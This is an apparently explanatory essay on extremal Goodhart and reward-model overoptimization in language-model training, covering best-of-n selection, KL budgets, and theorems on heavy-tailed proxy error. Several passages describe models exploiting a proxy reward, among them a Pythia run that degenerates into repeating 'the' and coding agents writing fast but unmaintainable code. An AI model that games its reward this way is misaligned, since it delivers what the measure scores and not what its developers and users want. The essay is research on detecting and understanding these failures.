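# Extremal Goodhart: whether stronger optimization of a proxy approaches worst-case selection

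## What does it mean to optimize a proxy harder?

Extremal Goodhart is one way that selecting options by an imperfect measure can go wrong. The measure works tolerably well on the ordinary options that mild selection mostly picks, but harder selection reaches rare and strange options, whose high scores may have little to do with what anyone wanted. One argument in AI safety goes further and claims that hard enough selection behaves like an adversary choosing the option that best exploits the measure's flaws.

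Suppose someone asks a language model how to treat a burn. The model writes sixteen answers, a second network called the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the top score. This procedure is called best-of-n sampling. To build the reward model, the developers showed people pairs of answers, recorded which one they preferred, and trained the network to predict those choices. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes selection by a learned reward as standard practice wherever nobody can check the answers directly. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than training the model with reinforcement learning.

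The true goal, V, is what the designer wants, expressed as a number for each answer. The proxy, U, is the score that the system optimizes instead, here the reward model's output. The error, X, is U − V, so it is positive when the proxy overrates an answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the same relation as U = V + X. An answer with V = 3 and X = 5 scores 8, so it beats a better answer with V = 7 and no error. The base distribution is how the candidates are distributed before any selection. In the example, it is the distribution of the language model's answers, which are mostly passable, occasionally excellent and very rarely bizarre.

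Most of the mathematics requires V to be a number, which is an idealization. Sriraman and Block point out that if people only compare answers in pairs, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking those comparisons imply.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past statistics tends to break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, now known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, including the extremal one. The law as usually stated is not quantitative, so asking what happens as optimization gets stronger requires a way to vary and measure the strength of optimization.

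### Three ways to turn the dial

Optimization pressure is how far selection by the proxy moves the choice away from the base distribution. In best-of-n sampling, n controls this pressure, and at n = 1 there is no selection. Each additional draw increases the chance of finding an excellent answer, but also the chance of finding one that the reward model badly overrates.

Threshold selection is simpler still. It discards every candidate that scores below some cutoff c, then picks at random from the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant use it as their basic model, in which a regulator permits only system states that score at least c. Kwa and colleagues suggest it could model an agent that takes any action that is good enough. They regard it as less realistic than a KL penalty or cap for language model training, but it is convenient for theory because the only thing to work out is the average V among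 the remaining candidates.

The remaining method changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the language model until it produces high-scoring answers on its own, and they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q it is

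$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

To compute the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, we draw many answers from the new model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new model than under the old one, and average the results. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If every answer the new model writes is ten times as likely as it was under the old model, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

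RLHF then looks for the policy π (the field's word for a model's distribution over answers) that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, reproduce: the new probability of an answer y is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β). Each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 1, a lead of two points multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7. At β = 0.5 the same lead multiplies them by about 55. So a weaker penalty means more pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, set the dial directly instead: they maximize the proxy subject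 to a KL budget, D_KL ≤ K.

Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert notes that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out, partly because rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are. KL is still a useful gauge without the penalty. In one run Lambert shows, with β set to zero, the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL rose and then fluctuated.

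### Reading the dial

For threshold selection, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the share of candidates kept. Keeping the top thousandth gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

Best-of-n takes one more step. Rank all possible answers by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw from the base distribution is equally likely to land at any percentile. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so that is also the factor by which selection makes an answer at percentile u more likely. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

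$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | KL (nats) | Threshold with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | top 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | top 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | top 1 in 22,000 |

Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 multiplies the work by sixty but adds only about four nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went as far as 60,000 answers in tracking how a stand-in for V rises and then falls as optimization increases. Reaching twenty nats would take about 1.3 billion answers per question. This is why OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization and uses reinforcement learning for more.

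The formula assumes that no two draws coincide, which researchers overlooked for some years. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it gives only an upper bound on the KL. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, selection can at most return the better output every time, so the KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact for long answers that the model almost never repeats word for word.

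### Why a nat is not a fixed amount of pressure

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, so ten nats of reinforcement learning should not be treated as equal to ten nats of best-of-n sampling. They found clean trends with KL within a single method, but KL grows very differently in the two methods. It grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, and roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain, and also to produce the same damage.

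A trained model can move far from its base model without changing U or V. If the base model opens its answers with any of 1,000 stock greetings, equally often, and the trained version always uses the same one, that change alone produces a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, more than picking the best of 1,000 answers does.

The opposite case, where a small change in the model's distribution can matter more than a large one, is more worrying. Suppose the base model gives some dangerous piece of advice once in a million replies and the trained model gives it once in a thousand. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence between them is about 0.006 nats, compared with about 0.19 nats for picking the better of two answers.

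How much a small shift from the base distribution can raise the average score depends on the distribution's tails. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the base distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, there is always another distribution with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero. That distribution only needs to make enormous scores slightly more common.

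### Average error, worst-case error and three separate claims

The usual measures of a reward model's quality are averages over the base distribution. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected value of X², the proxy's squared error, over answers that the base model writes. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the proxy and the true goal disagree about which of two such answers is better. Both are average-case claims, because developers train reward models on typical outputs and so have evidence about those. A worst-case claim would limit the proxy's error on *every* allowed answer, including one that the base model writes once in a billion attempts.

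A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail when it is used to select the best of many answers. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores about 99 in 100 answers exactly right but gives full marks to the other one, which is worthless. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, and a user who sees a single sampled answer will rarely notice a problem. But a sample of 500 answers has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one worthless answer. If it does, and no good answer also gets full marks, selecting the highest-scoring answer gives the user a worthless one.

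The extreme case for comparison is worst-case selection, in which an adversary picks the allowed candidate that is worst for V. How bad that candidate is can depend on which candidates are allowed, since an adversary restricted to answers that score above 0.9 may have far fewer candidates to choose from than one who can pick anything.

The argument that strong optimization amounts to worst-case selection combines three claims, each stronger than the one before. The weakest is that guarantees based on average error disappear. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, since the answer has to appear among the n draws. The mean squared error of the chosen answer can therefore be up to n times the base model's. Huang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in V includes the square root of this maximum, √(n·ε²), where ε² is the mean squared error under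 the base model. With ε² = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, that term reaches 1 at n = 100. From there on the bound doesn't rule out any possible shortfall, but this is not evidence of an actual shortfall.

A stronger claim is that the chosen candidate has a very large error. This is true only if badly overrated answers exist, the search reaches them, and they outscore the good ones. If the worthless answers in the example had scored 0.9 and the excellent ones 1, drawing more answers would eventually have helped.

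The strongest claim, that optimizing a proxy harder leads to the worst possible outcome, does not hold in general. Suppose three answers clear a cutoff of U = 0.9. The first has U = 0.99 and V = 0.5, the second has U = 0.93 and V = 0.9, and the third has U = 0.91 and V = 0. Picking the highest U yields the first answer, an error of nearly half the scale, but if the base model's answers have an average V of 0.3, the user is still better off than with no selection. The adversary would pick the third answer. The two choices are sure to match only if the answer with the highest U also has the lowest V of those allowed, and picking the highest U doesn't guarantee that.

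## How does ordinary proxy error differ from failure at the extremes?

In regressional Goodhart, the candidate with the highest proxy score is worse than its score suggests, but on average still better than the one milder selection would have picked. In extremal Goodhart, the familiar relation between score and goal no longer holds, so selecting harder can make the outcome worse. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced both terms in 2017 in a taxonomy of four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant developed further in a 2018 paper.

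The taxonomy also includes causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the sport to grow taller. Causal Goodhart can't arise when a system only picks among existing candidates, as best-of-n does. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims manipulates the proxy, as when college players exaggerate their height to impress professional scouts.

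### Regressional Goodhart: the winner is overrated

Suppose a coach recruits by height alone. Height helps in basketball, so a random seven-footer (2.13 m) in his twenties would probably play pretty well, but he would probably not be good enough for the NBA. A man of 6 ft 3 in (1.91 m), meanwhile, has been the league's most valuable player. The coach gets a better player than he would by picking at random, but a worse one than the player's height might lead him to expect.

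The simplest mathematical version takes V and X to be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero, and sets U = V + X. To find how good a candidate with score u is on average, split V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = kU + R, and choose k so that R is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because X is independent of V. The covariance of kU with U is k times Var(V) + Var(X). For R to have no covariance with U, these must be equal, which fixes k. With normal variables, being uncorrelated also means being independent, so R averages zero at every score. Hence

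$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. Half of any score is V and the other half is error, on average.

Suppose we select the candidate with the highest score U out of 1,000. U has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that places the largest of 1,000 normal draws 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, on average. The winner therefore scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is V and 2.3 is error. Anyone who expected V to equal the score would get half the value they expected. But a V of 2.3 is still very good, since only about one candidate in 90 does as well.

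| Draws | Winner's U | Winner's V | Highest V among the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the number of draws grows, the winner's V rises, and so does the gap between its proxy score and its V. A much noisier proxy slows the rise in V but doesn't reverse it. If the error has nine times the variance of V, the winner of 1,000 draws scores about 10 on the proxy and has a V of about 1, compared with 0 for the average candidate.

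This result depends on the shape of the distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimizing the proxy becomes useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret a fall in V under harder selection as a sign that the noise has a different shape or that another kind of Goodhart is involved.

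Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", because every inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail. However, a user who knows the variances can avoid disappointment by multiplying each score by the fraction above to get an unbiased forecast. In the normal case this doesn't change the ranking, so the same candidate wins. A second proxy, such as a score on test data set aside during training, also gives a fair estimate of the winner's value if its error is independent of the first proxy's error.

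Sometimes the correction also changes which candidate is chosen. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, part of the Embedded Agency series by Demski and Garrabrant, considers a V with variance 1 and an error of either +10 or −10, with equal odds. A candidate that scores 9.5 almost certainly has a V of −0.5, because the alternative, a V of 19.5, is extremely unlikely. A candidate that scores −9 almost certainly has a V of 1. Selecting by expected V therefore takes the second candidate, even though the first has the higher raw score. This correction is often too hard to compute, and it is only as trustworthy as the assumptions about how V and the error are distributed.

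### Extremal Goodhart: the relation turns

Among ordinary people, a few extra inches of height help in basketball. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The pituitary disorder that made him so tall also caused these problems, so a coach who extended the trend from ordinary players would have wrongly expected him to be a star.

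Garrabrant's mathematical example starts with the same normal curves and adds a boundary. Let U and V each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, so that a candidate with score u has an average V of 0.8u. Then suppose that no candidate can have U² + V² greater than 25. This boundary, a circle of radius 5, represents the impossibility of being extraordinary on both U and V.

The trend line V = 0.8U meets the circle where 1.64·U² = 25, at about U = 3.9 and V = 3.1. Beyond that point, no candidates lie on the trend line. At U = 4.8, V can be at most √(25 − 23.04) = 1.4, while the trend line is at 3.8. At U = 5, the only candidate has V = 0.

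| U | V on the trend line | Highest V the boundary allows | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Average V peaks at about 2.7, a little before the line reaches the circle, and then falls. The boundary now determines what the search finds, instead of the correlation that made U a useful proxy.

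The candidate at U = 5 has an error of 5, equal to its entire score, but its V of 0 is the average for unselected candidates. The circle also contains candidates with V close to −5, but their scores are close to 0, so a search for high U avoids them. An adversary free to choose any candidate would choose one of these. In this example, the candidate with the highest proxy score has a very large error but is far from the worst possible outcome.

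It is easy to build an example in which fully optimizing a proxy selects the worst option, just as worst-case selection would. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a language model three possible outputs. Two common ones, each with probability 0.49, have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. A rare one, with probability 0.02, has quality 0.4. The reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strong in the rare output, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. When outputs are sampled at these probabilities, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, yet the rare output has the highest reward and the lowest quality.

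In this example, best-of-n helps at first. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, mostly because the good common output beats the mediocre one. With more draws, the rare output is more likely to appear in the sample, and average quality falls. By 19 draws it is below the single-draw average, and by 100 draws it is about 0.47.

### Why ordinary data gives no warning

In the circle example, a developer could not reliably spot the turn in advance by checking the proxy against V on a sample of typical candidates. The boundary removes only about one candidate in 5,000, so a sample of 1,000 from the uncut distribution has about a four in five chance of containing nothing the boundary forbids. Such a sample could just as well have come from the cut distribution, where only about one candidate in 80,000 scores above 3.9. The developer would see a strong correlation of 0.8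 and almost certainly no points from the region where it fails.

*Robust Delegation* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Interpolation estimates values between observed points. Extrapolation extends the pattern beyond them, where many curves that fit the observed points equally well disagree. More data of the same kind helps slowly, because it adds mostly ordinary candidates. The proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, yet a somewhat stronger optimizer can behave very differently.

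In principle, a good enough prior (a probability distribution over how the world might be) would account for the danger. A developer who assigns some probability to a hidden boundary would trust a score of 4.8 less than one of 3.5. MIRI doubts that developers can rely on this, because the search now selects proposals that look good under that prior. Such a search may find a failure that the prior does not cover.

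How much search it takes before the proxy fails varies enormously. Finding a candidate with U = 4.8 inside the circle by random sampling would take several hundred billion draws, so best-of-n would in practice stop near the peak. In the three-output example, the decline starts at the fifth draw. Failure depends on whether the search has reached the bad region, and the amount of computing is a poor guide to that. Manheim (2019) similarly argues in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* that a long search does not by itself indicate extremal results, since the search may be inefficient.

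### Two routes to an extremal failure

The 2018 paper divides extremal Goodhart into "model insufficiency" and "change in regime".

In model insufficiency, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the developer has learned a simplified version of it that is accurate only in the region where the data came from. Manheim and Garrabrant's example from machine learning is underfitting, where someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. Suppose the truth is V = U − U³/100 and the developer has only seen scores between −2 and 2. There the simple rule V = U is never off by more than 0.08. But V peaks at 3.8 when U is about 5.8, returns to 0 at U = 10, and is −60 at U = 20. (Garrabrant also counts many cases of overfitting as extremal.)

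In a change of regime, the relation is different in the extreme region, so a developer who learned the ordinary relation perfectly could still be wrong there. The paper's example is a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle, so readings near the top of its scale go with more damage than the earlier pattern would imply. Sometimes the instrument works but the physical process changes. For example, wind speed depends on height differently inside the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, than above it.

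The paper's simple model of a regime change sets V = U + x up to a cutoff a, and V = U + y beyond it. If x = 0, y = −4 and a = 5, V drops from 5 to 1 at the cutoff, then rises again with U. An optimizer that pushes U above 9 would therefore reach a higher V than one that stops at the cutoff.

So an extremal failure can end at an ordinary outcome, as in the circle, get worse without limit, as in the cubic, or amount to a single drop in V. Calling a failure extremal means only that the earlier relation between the proxy and V has broken down in the region the search has reached. An argument that strong optimization ends in disaster must separately establish how V behaves there.

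### Are these really separate categories?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law, because selection does not make the measure worse. If taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse among the tallest players. The post proposes keeping the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies, though it grants that this error may be larger than people naively expect.

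Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already clarified some of this, including the link to "tails come apart", the fact that even with a strong correlation, the candidate highest on U is usually not the one highest on V. This explains why the selected candidate is usually not the best one available, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about whether selection makes the proxy worse.

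Whether the proxy gets worse at the top depends on what one means by worse. In the model with unit variances, U and V have a correlation of 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.3 among the top 1 percent by score, because those scores span a narrow range. The post mentions this effect and sets it aside. That seems right here, because an extra point of U still goes with an extra half point of V at the top of the range, which is what matters when deciding whether to search harder. Manheim and Garrabrant's introduction describes the problem as optimization continuing until it is "ineffective or harmful", and in the normal model it never becomes either. The term "regressional Goodhart" is still worth keeping because people take winners' scores at face value, but this kind of error is no evidence that strong optimization is dangerous.

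The two categories differ in more than degree, even though the random seven-footer and Wadlow are both worse at basketball than their height would suggest. In the circle example, V eventually falls as U rises because of the boundary. Without the boundary, V would keep rising with U however noisy the proxy was, because more normal noise would flatten the slope but could never make it negative.

Garrabrant accepts that the two cannot be completely separated, since regressional error is present whenever the proxy is imperfect. A candidate at U = 4.5 inside the circle is overrated partly for that reason and partly because of the boundary. The distinction also blurs in practice because even a purely regressional forecast becomes an extrapolation if the search goes far enough. The million-draw row of the first table relies on the bell curve still holding for the rarest candidate in a million, which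 nobody can check by measuring a few hundred candidates.

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, instead classifies the failures by what someone got wrong about a causal diagram linking an intervention, the target and the measurement. Extremal Goodhart is a special case of being wrong about a function, meaning how much one variable changes with another. Regressional Goodhart is represented by an extra arrow in the diagram, through which the intervention raises the measurement by a path that bypasses the target. Under this classification the two failures differ in kind, although it fits deliberate interventions better than picking the best of some existing answers.

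*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that the 2018 paper separates cases without fully formalizing them, and sorts Goodhart effects by strength instead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise call the law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. This scheme addresses what hard selection does to V more directly, because it classifies effects by their result. Garrabrant's categories describe the mechanism, which is more useful for fixing the proxy.

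Recent papers also use the term "regressional" differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to coding agents, defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure. Its example is an agent told to make code fast, which writes fast but unmaintainable code under hard optimization. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum. Under the 2018 paper's definitions, a relation that holds under ordinary effort but breaks at high intensity would be extremal. A finding of "regressional Goodhart" in current work can therefore mean either that the winner was overrated or that the proxy had stopped working, and telling which requires measurements of V.

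## When does hard selection still help, and when does it gain nothing?

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, V keeps rising as selection gets stronger. But if the probability of an error falls slowly enough as its size increases, V rises for a while and then falls back to the average of the base distribution, so the extra selection gains nothing.

### What a very high score is made of

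Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by asking which combinations of V and the error X most often produce a very high total. Suppose V and X are independent standard normal variables and a candidate scores 10. The density of a standard normal is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so five points of V and five of error have a relative density of e⁻²⁵, while ten points of error and no V have a relative density of e⁻⁵⁰. The even split is therefore about 70 billion times likelier. Each additional point is harder to reach in a normal distribution. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent reach five. A very high total is therefore most likely to combine a fair amount of V with a fair amount of error.

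Now suppose both densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed. A total of 100 split into 50 and 50 has a relative density of e⁻¹⁴·¹, while a split into 100 and 0 has e⁻¹⁰, about 60 times as much. Each extra point reduces the density by a smaller factor the further out a component already is, so a very high total almost always comes from one huge component. For densities of the form exp(−|x|ᵖ), the change from an even split to one dominant component comes at p = 1, the exponential.

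The huge component can be V rather than error. If V and the error X have the same heavy tail, a top candidate's score is about equally likely to be nearly all V or nearly all error, and average V still grows with the score. If V has the much heavier tail, the top scores are nearly all V and hard selection works very well. If the error has the much heavier tail, average V in the limit of hard selection is no higher than with no selection at all, which Thomas and Kwa call "catastrophic Goodhart".

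One reader objected that ending up where you started is not a catastrophe. The authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that alignment training has failed if it leaves a language model no better than its base model.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose half of all candidates are good (V = 1), half are worthless (V = 0), and the error is independent of V. A candidate with score u has an error of u − 1 if it is good and u if it is worthless. The odds that it is good are therefore the error's density at u − 1 divided by its density at u. The table gives the share of good candidates at each score when the error is standard normal, Laplace (whose density falls as exp(−|x|)), or Student's t with three degrees of freedom (whose density eventually falls as 1/x⁴).

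| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

Under normal error, a high score is excellent evidence of a good candidate. Under Laplace error, the evidence stops improving at a score of 1, because each extra point of error is e times rarer. Under Student's t error, the share of good candidates peaks at about 76 percent near a score of 2.3. It then declines towards the original half, because an error of 100 is barely rarer than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about V.

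Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that these three outcomes cover every independent error with a reasonably regular tail, provided V is bounded. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. Then

$$\lim_{u \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]}.$$

For normal errors, λ is infinite, and the limit is the highest possible V. For the Laplace error, λ is 1, and the formula gives e/(1 + e), the 73 percent in the table. For errors with a power-law tail, λ is 0, and the limit is the plain average of V.

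### The theorems for an unbounded goal

When V has no upper limit, its own tail matters too. Kwa and colleagues proved that under threshold selection, E[V | U ≥ t] falls back to E[V] as the cutoff t rises, if V and X are independent and three further conditions hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and it means that when two independent errors add up to a very large number, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it.
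- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

A candidate with goal value v passes the cutoff t if its error is at least t − v. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ and the cutoff is 1,000. A candidate with V = 10 needs an error of 990, and its chance of passing is only 3 percent higher than that of a candidate with V = 0. As the cutoff rises, this advantage shrinks toward zero, and the candidates that pass have almost the same distribution of V as the ones that fail. Candidates whose V alone takes them most of the way to the cutoff would still have a large advantage, but the third condition makes them too rare to matter.

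The result reverses when the error has light tails. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. With standard normal error and a cutoff of 10, a candidate with V = 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0, and the ratio grows with the cutoff. As the cutoff rises, candidates above any given level of V therefore come to make up nearly all of those that pass.

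The condition on the error requires a tail lighter than every exponential, so an exponential error does not satisfy it, even though it counts as light-tailed. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with a mean of 1, average V levels off at 1 as selection gets harder.

Kwa and colleagues state a similar theorem for a KL penalty in place of a cutoff. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the factor for X doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V has the same distribution as if the developers had optimized it directly with the same β. If V is standard normal, its average is 1/β, which grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The theorem is stated for all light-tailed errors, but this argument again works only if the tail is lighter than every exponential. With an exponential error,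 the average of exp(X/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and then no optimal policy exists.

These results all describe limits, which can take a very large number of draws to approach. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, giving V twice the standard deviation of X, so that most of the variation in scores came from the goal. With normal error, V rose steadily. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student's t error, V peaked between about 100 and 1,000 draws and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked at around 100,000. Gui and colleagues tried Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, which are heavy-tailed but look very much like a normal distribution, and saw no decline in up to 512 draws. By the theorem, V must still eventually return to its average, but that probably doesn't matter to someone drawing only 512 answers.

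### How a huge score can cost almost no KL

When the scores themselves are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues get an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence by picking a very high cutoff t and making scores above it slightly more common, leaving everything else in proportion. Suppose the base model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so that scores above t average 1.5t.

| Cutoff t | Chance of exceeding t, base model | Chance after the change | KL (nats) | Gain in average score |
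|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 15 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0005 | 15,000 |

Raising the chance that the score U exceeds t to c/t adds at least roughly c to the average score. The KL divergence this requires is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, whatever c is. For an exponential tail, the logarithm equals t, so the divergence stays at about c nats however large t is. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, for light tails in general, a limit on KL divergence limits the average score.

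The construction also works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so we can raise the probability of every answer above the cutoff by the same factor. In the table's last row, the new model behaves like the old one in all but about one answer in 100,000. If V is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably with so little KL. This part doesn't require assuming independence.

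The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training against a fixed penalty would more likely push both the reward and the KL up, which might let V rise too. They worry more about developers who hold KL at a target. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, giving up some quality loses little reward and frees KL for more extreme exploits. Capping the reward prevents the runaway case, but it can also remove an incentive the designer wanted. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

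To test whether this can happen in training, they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, using reinforcement learning with a KL target of 0.5. A reward model stood in for V, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They chose the error and left the reward uncapped, so the run confirms the mechanism but gives little evidence about how often it arises.

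### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write G for the goal (V here), M for the measure (U) and ξ for the discrepancy between them (X). They keep the top share α of candidates by score and ask whether U and V are still correlated among those. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative.

When U = V + X and X is a power-law error independent of V, U and V can still be negatively correlated among the top scorers. This is because the larger the error a candidate needs to pass the cutoff, the further its error exceeds that minimum on average. Suppose the density of the error falls as 1/x⁴, so that errors above x average 1.5x, and the cutoff is 100. Candidates with V = 0 need an error of at least 100, so those that pass have an average error, and an average score, of 150. Candidates with V = 1 need an error of at least 99, so those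 that pass have an average error of 148.5 and an average score of 149.5, which is slightly lower despite their higher V.

The 2025 scheme of strong, weak and benign effects uses the same letters but is based on the average of V itself, so the same case can get a different label. An effect is benign if the correlation falls to zero while average V still approaches its maximum, weak if average V stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if average V approaches its minimum.

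| Error | Average V under ever harder selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | 2025 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with normal V | Grows without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Exponential, with V uniform between 0 and 1 | Levels off below 1 | Weak | Weak |
| Power law, with V uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises, then returns to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |
| Thickest tail where V is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

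The power-law row is the easiest to misread. "Strong" there means that past some point, more selection lowers V, but only back to its starting average. Independent error can't push V below that.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb that the share of candidates kept should not fall below √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between U and V. For ρ = 0.99 this limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies to a bounded goal, where the candidates kept at the limit already have nearly the best possible V, so stricter selection can gain little. In one of their examples, the goal and the error both have power-law tails, but the goal's is thinner. The rule would have put the limit there at about one candidate in 256, but the correlation among the candidates kept turned negative only at about one in four million.

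### When the error depends on the goal

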